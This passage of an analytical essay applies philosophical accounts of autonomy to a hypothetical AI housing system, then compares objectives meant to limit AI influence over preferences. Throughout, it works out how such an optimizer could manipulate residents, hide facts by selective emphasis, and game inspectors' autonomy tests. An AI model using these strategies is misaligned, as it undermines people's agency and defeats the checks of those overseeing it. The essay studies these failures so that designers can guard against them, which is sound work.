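In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele holds that a person doesn't possess a value autonomously if she is compelled to have it, regardless of what she would say about her history. According to Weimer, she is compelled if she acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and if, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. Being practically unable to shed it means that her own psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions in which she could, and that those conditions won't arise in any other way.

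Mele makes two exceptions. A person isn't compelled if she arranged the bypassing herself. She also isn't compelled if she has, or once had, other values that would support the new one, unless those values are also unsheddable and came from bypassing she didn't ask for.

Vera fails the test if she can't shed her new love of small flats and nothing in her old outlook favoured it. An optimizer can avoid either condition. It could install a love she could shed with effort, then make sure she never has a reason to try. Or it could look for an old value that supports living in a small flat. Vera has probably cared about thrift or living near friends at some point, and either might be enough for her to pass.

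Mele later proposed a narrower condition for responsibility, which he restates in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025). It excuses someone for an action if

1. for years, her values ruled out even wanting to do that kind of thing,
2. she was responsible for having those values,
3. very recent manipulation, for which she wasn't responsible and to which she didn't consent, suddenly and radically changed them, and
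4. the change left her unable to do otherwise, or able to only because of the new values.

The kind woman whom psychologists turn into a killer fits this condition well. Vera probably doesn't, because even someone who loves gardens may have wanted a flat when the gutters needed clearing on a wet Sunday. De Marco points out that the condition also doesn't excuse people who could do otherwise partly because of values they already had. The system could therefore make the condition inapplicable to Vera by leaving her a few of her old reasons for wanting a house. Mele doesn't claim that people are responsible whenever the condition fails to apply, but he leaves open what else would excuse them.

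Under either version, Hana's history contains nothing objectionable, because the assistant worked through her ability to assess her values and no change was sudden. But she heard only what the system selected. In ten years it never mentioned that her neighbours with gardens knew each other better, because that wouldn't have helped to fill the flats. A defender could still say that this is the right result, since Hana heard true things, thought them over and changed her mind, as people should. But selecting what someone hears controls the information they judge with, even though it doesn't bypass their judgement.

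Like Ernie in the zygote case, Lucia began life with no capacities to bypass. Mele's wording covers even fairly modest capacities, so it gives her some protection as she grows. His example is Mickey, a kind little boy who is barely old enough to be responsible for anything. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey if manipulators gave him a rascal's values overnight and he gleefully did something nasty the next morning. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions, so he had played a small part in forming the values they erased. McKenna thinks the important question is whether small children's first values are bad enough to impair their moral agency. How the children acquire those values doesn't matter to him, because it is luck either way.

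By Mele's reasoning, it would be wrong for the system to replace Lucia's tastes when she was seven, but by then she already had the tastes it was aiming for. By McKenna's reasoning, a love of small flats is harmless. So neither gives the inspector grounds for failing her.

### Taking responsibility for how she decides

Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for actions that come from their "own, reasons-responsive mechanism" (quoted in Coates 2007, *Manipulation and Hard Compatibilism*). A mechanism is the process that leads to an action, such as ordinary practical reasoning. A person makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do that, she must see that her choices affect the world, accept that she is a fair target for attitudes like gratitude and resentment, and base both beliefs appropriately on her evidence. Most people do this gradually as they grow up.

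Whether Vera passes depends on how the inspector counts mechanisms. She took responsibility for her practical reasoning as a teenager. If the device changed only the desires she reasons with, she still decides by a process she owns. If it gave her a new mechanism, she hasn't had time to take responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza can say that such a sweeping change creates a new mechanism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism notes that they rely on examples and have no principled way to tell when a mechanism is the same. Even if the mechanism is new, Vera may come to own it within a year, as she sees the effects of her choices and other people praise or criticise them, so the system could simply delay offering her the lease.

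Lucia seems to pass Fischer's test, since her nursery teachers showed her that her choices had effects and other children were angry when she broke their toys. Several critics object that a manipulator can produce every part of this process, including the person's view of herself. Fischer partly agrees. He accepts that Plum is responsible, but not to blame, in the three of Pereboom's cases that involve manipulation or strict training. Fischer also thinks that responsibility doesn't require autonomy, so passing his test wouldn't show that Lucia governs herself.

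If an optimizer's objective includes this condition, the system gets credit when people take responsibility for how they decide, so it has reason to teach them to. An unpleasant result could be that residents leave school convinced that wherever they end up living is their own doing.

| Condition | Vera (overnight) | Hana (ten years) | Lucia (from birth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin: nobody subverted her reflection | fails | passes if the assistant was open about its purpose | unclear |
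| Christman, 1991: she would not have resisted | fails | passes if judged step by step | passes if her adult self is the judge |
| Christman, 2009: she would not disown it | fails unless the device also changed how she reflects | probably passes | probably passes |
| Mele: the value is not compelled | fails if she can't shed it and no older value supports it | passes | passes, apart from any later bypassing |
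| Fischer and Ravizza: she owns the mechanism | fails if it is new | passes | passes unless a designed upbringing is not "appropriate" |

### Whether a past is necessary

Mele's requirement is negative because it only rules out certain kinds of past, while Fischer and Ravizza's is positive because it requires a past in which the person came to see herself in a certain way. The difference matters when records are missing. If nobody knows what happened in Lucia's nursery, she passes a negative test because the inspector has found no bypassing, unless the system has to prove that there was none. She fails a positive test until someone produces evidence that the right things happened. Since the system may keep the records, a positive test looks safer, but the optimizer can also use it to work out what evidence to produce. If residents must have tried other kinds of home, the optimizer can meet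 the requirement by offering each of them a month in a cottage with a leaking roof in January, which would probably put them off cottages.

Fischer has defended a positive requirement by comparing responsibility with other things that depend on their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a dollar bill, which is genuine only if the government produced it in the authorised way. If scraps of paper and ink came together by chance into a perfect copy, no one would have forged it, but it still wouldn't be a genuine dollar. Similarly, the absence of a manipulator might not be enough to make someone's values her own.

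Mele replies that stories about brainwashing show only that certain pasts disqualify people from being responsible. To show that responsible people need a past of the right kind, Fischer would have to deal with instant agents, imaginary beings who begin life as fully formed adults. Mele's example is Athena, who appears by magic with a rich set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of the values if she chooses. If such a being is possible, he sees nothing to stop those values from being autonomously hers from her first moment. She would then be able to act responsibly without having done anything before.

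She may not be possible. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a being who came about like this would have no thoughts, because thoughts get their content partly from past dealings with the world. Mele therefore adds a less magical case. Scientists grow a human body that is never conscious, copy a normal adult's entire psychology into it, and wake it up to make one moral decision before it dies a minute later. Mele says he doesn't know whether this being is responsible for the decision. He argues that a negative requirement doesn't depend on the answer, and that a positive one adds little if it requires only that the person has acted at least once before.

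He also objects to the historical part of Fischer and Ravizza's condition. In his example, Phil is a kind man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One Friday night, surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief, and on Saturday Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Phil now sees himself as a fair target for praise, but he didn't get this belief from his experience. Few readers would conclude that he isn't responsible for his good deed.

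A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute. The people who apply to the housing system are ordinary people with pasts, so the designer can require evidence that those pasts were suitable, even if the Athena example shows that autonomy doesn't strictly need a suitable past.

In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr uses the beginning of an ordinary life to argue against both kinds of requirement. When a child first becomes responsible for something, she acts from a character that is entirely a matter of luck. So unless nobody is ever responsible, people can be responsible while acting from a character they did nothing to form. Cyr thinks Beth is in the same position after the brainwashing, so her history can't rule out her responsibility either. Mele would deny that the positions are the same, because Beth had values of her own that the brainwashers erased.

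Cyr does think history affects how responsible people are, since those who had less control over their character have less control over what they do. So Beth is less responsible than Ann for staying late to review a manuscript. As Beth reflects on and refines her new values, luck explains less of her character and she becomes more responsible.

If autonomy works in the same way, the housing system would lose only temporarily by engineering Vera's preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full autonomy is worth b points a year. Vera earns 0.4b in the first year after the change and 0.1b more each year until she reaches the full amount in her seventh. The system loses a total of 2.1b over the first six years. If housing her in a flat saves it the equivalent of 0.1b a year, it breaks even after 21 years and gains from then on. As in Carroll and colleagues' theorem, a lasting advantage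 outweighs a fixed loss over a long enough horizon.

### Teachers and indoctrinators

Any historical account has to allow for education. Dworkin's condition distinguishes teaching from indoctrination by whether it strengthens or weakens pupils' critical powers. An examiner can partly measure this by giving pupils bad arguments and seeing whether they find the faults. The test would need to include bad arguments for small flats, because a school could train pupils to reason very well about everything else.

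Christman's 1991 test suits children badly because they resist fractions and piano practice but rarely resist flattery. A fairer test would be whether a child would resist if she understood what the lessons were for, but nobody can observe that. An inspector can apply his 2009 test by telling grown-up pupils how their school shaped them and asking what they think of it. If they disown what they learned, that is good evidence against the school, but gratitude is only weak evidence in its favour, because successful indoctrination produces gratitude too.

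Fischer and Ravizza's condition barely separates teachers from indoctrinators unless the word "appropriate" makes the distinction. A strict sect, for example, may thoroughly teach its children that their choices have consequences and that they deserve blame for bad ones.

On Mele's account, a teacher works through whatever capacities a child has, while an indoctrinator bypasses them. But toddlers learn not to hit people before they can assess any reasons, so even good early teaching often bypasses their capacities. The later difference is whether the pupil can shed what she learned. Ishtiyaque Haji's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism describes, applies this test to the upbringing itself. A child's values are authentic only if she acquired them in a way that helped her learn to evaluate them and left her free not to act on them, so a child whose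 parents beat sweetness into her doesn't have authentic values. The encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy similarly describes a person whose education took away her ability to question her own attitudes, and who is therefore governed by her "programmers".

This ability is probably the best thing for an inspector to look for. He has to test how pupils respond to a reason to change their minds, because agreement with their teachers doesn't show that the ability is missing. Nearly all pupils also agree with their teachers that seven eights are fifty-six. Suppose 80% of people from the system's schools prefer small flats, and 40% of people from other schools do. The inspector shows both groups sound new evidence that noise in the flats is bad for sleep. If the figures fall to 60% and 30%, each group has lost a quarter of its supporters, and the system's pupils seem as open to this reason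 as the others. If the others fall to 30% but the system's pupils stay near 80%, he should suspect indoctrination.

A system that knows which evidence inspectors use can keep its pupils open to only that evidence. The results also come about twenty years too late to help the people who provide them.

An inspector could instead examine the teacher. By Klenk's standard for manipulation, a good teacher would give up a method if it stopped helping her pupils to see reasons. This is hard to check in a human teacher because it depends on what she would do and why. The housing system's objective is easier to examine because its designers wrote it down. If the system's score rises whenever a former pupil chooses a flat, the scoring rewards any lesson that produces that choice, whether or not the lesson gives pupils a good reason for it.

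## Writing limits on influence into the system's objective

Designers who don't want to reward such lessons can rewrite the objective. Most proposals use the dynamic-reward model, in which a person's cognitive state θ can change and R(θ, s, a) is the rating she would give action a in situation s while in that state. These proposals keep the optimizer but change which state's ratings count, how far ahead the optimizer plans, or which policies it may choose.

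### Ratings from the person she would have been

One objective, which Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts reward, uses the preferences a person would have had at each moment if the system had done nothing. P(θ, t) is the probability that she would have had preferences θ at time t in that case. The optimizer maximises the sum, over all times and preferences, of P(θ, t) × R(θ, s(t), a(t)). A campaign for small flats can't raise this score by changing a resident's tastes, because the ratings R come from a version of her who never saw the campaign.

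Unlike scoring by initial preferences, this method lets people's preferences change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, he would lose interest by the next step without the system. The best policy is to show him conspiracy theories once more, because he wants them at first, and then stop.

The objective can fail because it rates the system's effects on a real person using the preferences of a hypothetical person who never experiences those effects. Derek, for example, wants to be a poet but would hate the life. Without the assistant, he would never try it and would go on wanting it, so the objective rewards the assistant for keeping the real Derek writing. Clickbait causes a similar failure. A reader who has never fallen for it still finds it attractive, so the highest-scoring policy is to serve it at every step, even to a real reader who has stopped trusting it.

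The objective also excludes welcome changes in what people want. Suppose the housing system offers free cello lessons, and a resident who would never otherwise have touched a cello now badly wants a room to practise in. The system gets no reward for finding her one, because the imagined version of her without the system's influence has no use for it.

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a related method in 2022, which they call a path-specific objective. The designers draw a diagram of how an action can affect the score, either directly or by changing a person's preferences, which then change the score. They mark her preferences as "delicate", meaning that the system shouldn't use them as a means, and give no credit for effects that pass through them. In effect, they score the action as if her preferences were what they would have been under some default action.

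Suppose a resident rates a house at 7 and a flat at 4, and a campaign costing 1 point would raise her rating of the flat to 9. Under an ordinary objective, running the campaign and then choosing the flat scores 8, which is higher than the house's 7. A path-specific objective holds her rating of the flat at 4, so the same plan scores 3, which is lower than the house's 7.

This removes the system's reason to change her tastes but doesn't give it a reason to leave them alone. If the system demolishes houses to save money and residents stop wanting gardens as a result, the objective neither rewards nor penalizes that change. So the method is safest where preferences rarely shift by accident, a property its inventors call stability. Carroll and colleagues point out that stability seems to be missing from many real settings and from the simulated recommender in the 2022 paper itself.

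The designers must decide what else, besides preferences, to mark as delicate. If they mark only preferences, the system still gets full credit for flats it fills by using a ticked box or requiring six documents. If they also mark the options and how they are presented, the system gets no credit for most of what a housing system is supposed to do.

### Forbidding any change

Under a stricter objective, the system may maximise people's current ratings only with policies that don't change how their preferences would have developed. Carroll and colleagues write this as a constraint that each possible sequence of preferences θ(0), θ(1), θ(2) and so on must be as probable under the policy as it would be if the system did nothing.

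That rule excludes the housing campaign and many other actions. Suppose a resident has a 30% chance of coming to dislike her street because it is dark. If the system repairs the streetlights and the chance falls to 5%, it has changed how her preferences are likely to develop, which breaks the rule.

The constraint also misses some kinds of influence because it compares only probabilities. Suppose she would have had an even chance of coming to love small flats without the system's influence. The system could make her love them if a flat falls vacant next year and prevent her from loving them otherwise. If a vacancy is as likely as not, her overall chance of loving them is still one half, so the model's definition doesn't count this as influence, even though the system has decided what she wants.

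### Short horizons

Designers could instead make the system short-sighted, maximising only R(θ(t), s(t), a(t)) for the present step. This protects Bob, because his first exposure scores −100. It also limits what the system can learn, because a system trained to look only five steps ahead can't carry out a plan that needs ten.

The recommender that chooses clickbait is the standard counterexample. A longer horizon fixes this, but Carroll and colleagues note that it may also introduce slower strategies, such as making users addicted. They also construct a case in which influence is the best policy only when the horizon is an odd number of steps. Influencing the person earns 1 point at every step, while leaving her alone earns a small fraction of a point at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is therefore ahead after one step, behind after two, ahead after three, and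 so on.

Short horizons don't have a good record in experiments either. In work by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot that looked only one or two turns ahead still learned to encourage its most gullible users' harmful wishes. A housing system that optimizes only for today's signatures likewise still has an incentive to tick the box.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence as long as no version of the person that could come about would object. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, in every state θ that could come about, the person would give it a total rating at least as high as the one they would give to doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one such that switching to another can't raise the person's rating in some states without lowering it in others.

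The rule protects Bob, because his natural self would rather the system did nothing. But it also forbids the personal trainer, because Diana's tired self would rather be left on the couch. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably recommend it often in real situations.

Where the rule does allow action, it can leave a person rating his own life lower. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always falls one short of his target, so an AI can get him to two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. The rule permits this because every version of him, however anxious, would rather drink two units than one. Yet he rates his life at −1 a day if the AI does nothing and at −5 once he is frightened. Each version rates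 only the drinking and takes its own level of anxiety as given, so none of them rates becoming more anxious.

The veto also blocks more actions as the system gains power to change people. If the housing system could turn a resident into someone who hates insulation, that possible version of her could stop it from insulating her flat. A designer could exclude the selves that only manipulation would produce, but would first have to specify which selves those are.

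The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a milder condition for nudges, requiring only that the person approve of the nudge both before and after it. A resident who wants a garden could block the campaign under this test, but one who had never thought about gardens might not.

### How the eight objectives compare

The table gives the best policy under each of the eight objectives in four of the paper's examples. Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts as a would-be poet, the reader starts out trusting, and Diana starts out tired. The "privileged" objective scores everything by one state that the designers consider correct, such as the person's ideal self.

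| Ratings come from | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current preferences | convert him | leave him alone | news until the last step | nudge her |
| final preferences | convert him | push him, then stop at the end | news | nudge her |
| initial preferences | leave him alone | push him | clickbait | leave her alone |
| natural shifts | leave him alone | push him | clickbait | leave her alone |
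| current preferences, no change allowed | leave him alone | leave him alone | news | leave her alone |
| the present step only | leave him alone | push him | clickbait while she trusts it | leave her alone |
| a privileged state | depends on the state | depends on the state | depends on the state | depends on the state |
| every state, with a veto (ParetoUD) | leave him alone | leave him alone | news | leave her alone |

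Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harming Bob, Derek and the reader without requiring the designers to decide which version of each person is the correct one. Both methods avoid harm by leaving everyone alone.

Carroll and colleagues conclude from toy examples with a handful of states that all eight objectives are either risky or too cautious. The examples prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would, and an objective that failed only in contrived cases might still be usable. The researchers used their own judgement to decide which policies are undesirable, and they invite readers to disagree. They also did not rule out the possibility that a ninth objective could succeed. They briefly tried borrowing rules for combining different people's interests, but found no clear improvement.

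The model also assumes that the designers know every preference a person could have and how each would change. The paper argues that this strengthens its case, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. That is fair for the choice of objective, but a real designer would also have to measure the preferences and how they change. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count when a person changes.

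### What counts as doing nothing

The definition of influence and the natural-shift, constrained and veto objectives all need a baseline. A baseline is easy enough to imagine for a new system. But for a system that has assigned every home in the city for twenty years, "doing nothing" could mean giving nobody a home, repeating last year's policy, drawing lots, or bringing back the old housing office. Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues list studies that compare a feed with a chronological feed, another recommender, random posts, or no platform at all.

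If the baseline is last year's policy, small changes add up. A system allowed to move residents' tastes by 1 point a year from wherever they stood last year can move them 20 points in twenty years. If the baseline is how the city would be if it had never had the system, nobody can observe it. The system arranged Lucia's whole upbringing, so she has no earlier tastes to extrapolate from. Another city might serve for comparison, but it probably has a system of its own.

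Dependence on the system can also turn the veto rule from too strict to too lax. Once the system runs the boilers, a winter in which it does nothing is a cold one. Every version of a resident, including the one who longs for a garden, would prefer a small heated flat to a cold winter, so nearly any plan passes. An optimizer under this rule therefore has an incentive to make its absence as unpleasant as possible.

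Even a well-defined baseline may be a poor standard. Without the system, advertisers would still influence what residents want, and poverty would still lead some of them to want little. The constrained objective would preserve these influences, and would forbid the system from correcting a false advertisement if the correction changed anyone's tastes. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough where people's preferences are already developing under discrimination, addiction or violence, and that protecting someone's agency may then require intervening.

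A defender can answer that the baseline doesn't have to be good, because it only marks what this system is responsible for. Similarly, a doctor may not rewrite a patient's values just because advertisers have already influenced them. This is a reasonable basis for limiting the system but a poor one for setting a target, and the natural shifts reward uses the baseline as a target.

### Asking people how they may be changed

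A person's own views about changing could replace the baseline. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton et al., 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences, about what one's preferences are or should become, from preference-change preferences, about how they form. Both are meta-preferences in the broad sense. A resident might be happy to end up liking flats but object to getting there through hidden advertising. The paper adds that the usual appeal to what someone would want if calm and fully informed also depends on a meta-preference, since some people think their truest wishes come out when they are emotional.

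Meta-preferences could separate Bob from Diana, whose scores are otherwise identical. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate a change from one state to another, which their present model doesn't allow. On a good day, Diana might tell her trainer to ignore her when she is tired, while Bob would rate his conversion very low. But if that rating is only added to the total, a long enough horizon outweighs it, just as it outweighed the bonus for endorsement. Meta-preferences therefore have to limit which policies the system may use, and Kanwal and Tran treat them this way.

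Meta-preferences are part of the cognitive state, just as a taste for gardens is, so the system can change them first. It could spend three years promoting the idea that mature people let their city surprise them, then start promoting flats once residents have come to approve of being changed. Each stage would respect the meta-preferences they hold at the time. The economist David George argued in 2001 that second-order preferences can still ground a judgement about someone's welfare as long as they don't move in tandem with her first-order ones. The system has an incentive to move both together. Freezing residents' meta-preferences at the start would prevent that, but it would also hold a woman of fifty to what she thought at eighteen about how she might change.

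Nora Ammann, who calls this the problem of legitimate value change, looks at the process instead. She considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person can direct it, and illegitimate to the extent that it undermines her ability to do so. Someone who takes up jazz because she wants to learn to love it is directing the change, while a recruit whose sect cuts him off from his friends is losing the ability to direct his. This criterion would count against a system that hides alternatives or makes it hard to turn back. It is harder to apply to Hana, who could have stopped talking to her assistant at any time in ten years but never had a reason to.

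### A budget for influence

If nobody can say exactly which changes are legitimate, designers could limit their size. Kanwal and Tran propose this and call it bounded influence. They define the divergence, Δ(t), as the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and her expected preferences under a baseline policy. The sum of Δ(t) over the period must not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) must never exceed a cap δ. The baseline can vary with the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor.

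Suppose a resident's liking for flats would have stayed at 40 out of 100 without the system's influence. The divergence from 40 is measured each month, with a cap of 10 in any month and a budget of 60 for the sum over all months. If the system raises the liking by 1 point a month, the divergence is 1 in the first month, 2 in the second, and so on. In the tenth month it reaches the cap, and the sum is 55 of the 60 allowed.

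Kanwal and Tran mean the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits how far she is from the baseline at any one time, so the system could raise her liking by 10 points in one night. To limit speed, they would need to cap the change in that distance from one step to the next. The budget adds up the distance every month, so a one-point shift that she keeps for more than five years exceeds it, even if the shift came from learning something true.

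The formula also compares averages. If the system is equally likely to raise her liking for flats by 30 points or lower it by 30, her expected liking is still 40 and the measured influence is zero. The constrained objective would register this influence because it compares whole distributions.

A small shift in preferences can have a large effect on choices. Suppose people sign a lease on a flat once their liking for it passes 50, and 30% of residents are between 45 and 50. The system can raise each of them by 6 points and hold them there for ten months without exceeding its budget. By then they have signed ten-year leases, which still bind them after the system lets their preferences drift back.

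Bounded influence is one of five constraints in the proposal. Another forbids policies expected to increase a person's factual errors, which would rule out spreading a rumour that the ground under the houses is sinking. A third requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, and it is the only one of the five aimed at preventing her choices from shrinking. The remaining two protect her less. One limits conflict between her wishes and her deeper values, but a system can also reduce that conflict by changing the values. The other requires her to endorse what happened according to her preferences at the end, which are the ones the system can most easily influence in its favour. Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the budget and the baseline for others to settle.

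### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose system because they change and depend on context. It proposes aligning each system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant, for instance, would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

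Limits based on roles work well for Bob and Diana. A personal trainer's job includes urging tired people to exercise, but a news service's job doesn't include converting its readers. We can see this without measuring θ or imagining a world without the system. Similarly, an estate agent's role allows praising a flat but not hiding the damp.

But those human norms developed among people with limited power. A client who dislikes one estate agent can go to another, and no estate agent decides what the city builds or what its schools teach. A housing system that acts as estate agent and also makes those decisions has no established role to copy. It could also influence the residents who negotiate its standards by making them expect less from a housing office. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many systems, each with its own norms, than one powerful system serving everybody's combined preferences,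 so their proposal works partly by not building the kind of optimizer that makes the problem so hard.

### Rules that already apply

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues quote covered only subliminal techniques and physical or psychological harm.

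The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so it can cover an optimizer that nobody designed to manipulate. The European Commission's guidelines on the article, also from February 2025, recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. They include financial harm among the harms covered and exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

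Article 5 would probably prohibit the rumour about sinking ground if it led people to sell their houses at a loss, but probably not the campaign for small flats, because a warm, safe flat is hard to call a significant harm. The condition about decisions people "would not otherwise have taken" raises the baseline problem again, and a court would struggle to apply it to tastes that shifted over ten years. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It might not protect the gullible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, since gullibility isn't on that list.

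Developers' own rules have no such harm threshold. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells it not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This would catch Hana's assistant if it concealed why it kept talking about flats. The constitution also allows reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. Like every endorsement test, this one is weak if the reliance has shaped the reflection.

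OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, comes closest to describing what happened to Hana. It forbids a model to pursue its own agenda by steering users, and its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The assistant that never mentioned how well neighbours with gardens knew each other would break this rule if the agenda counted as its own. The wording is less clear if the assistant was carrying out the city's agenda, although OpenAI also commits not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation.

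These passages in both documents mainly cover how a model deals with the people it talks to. A chatbot could follow them and answer every question about the flats honestly while another part of the housing system closed the last street of houses.
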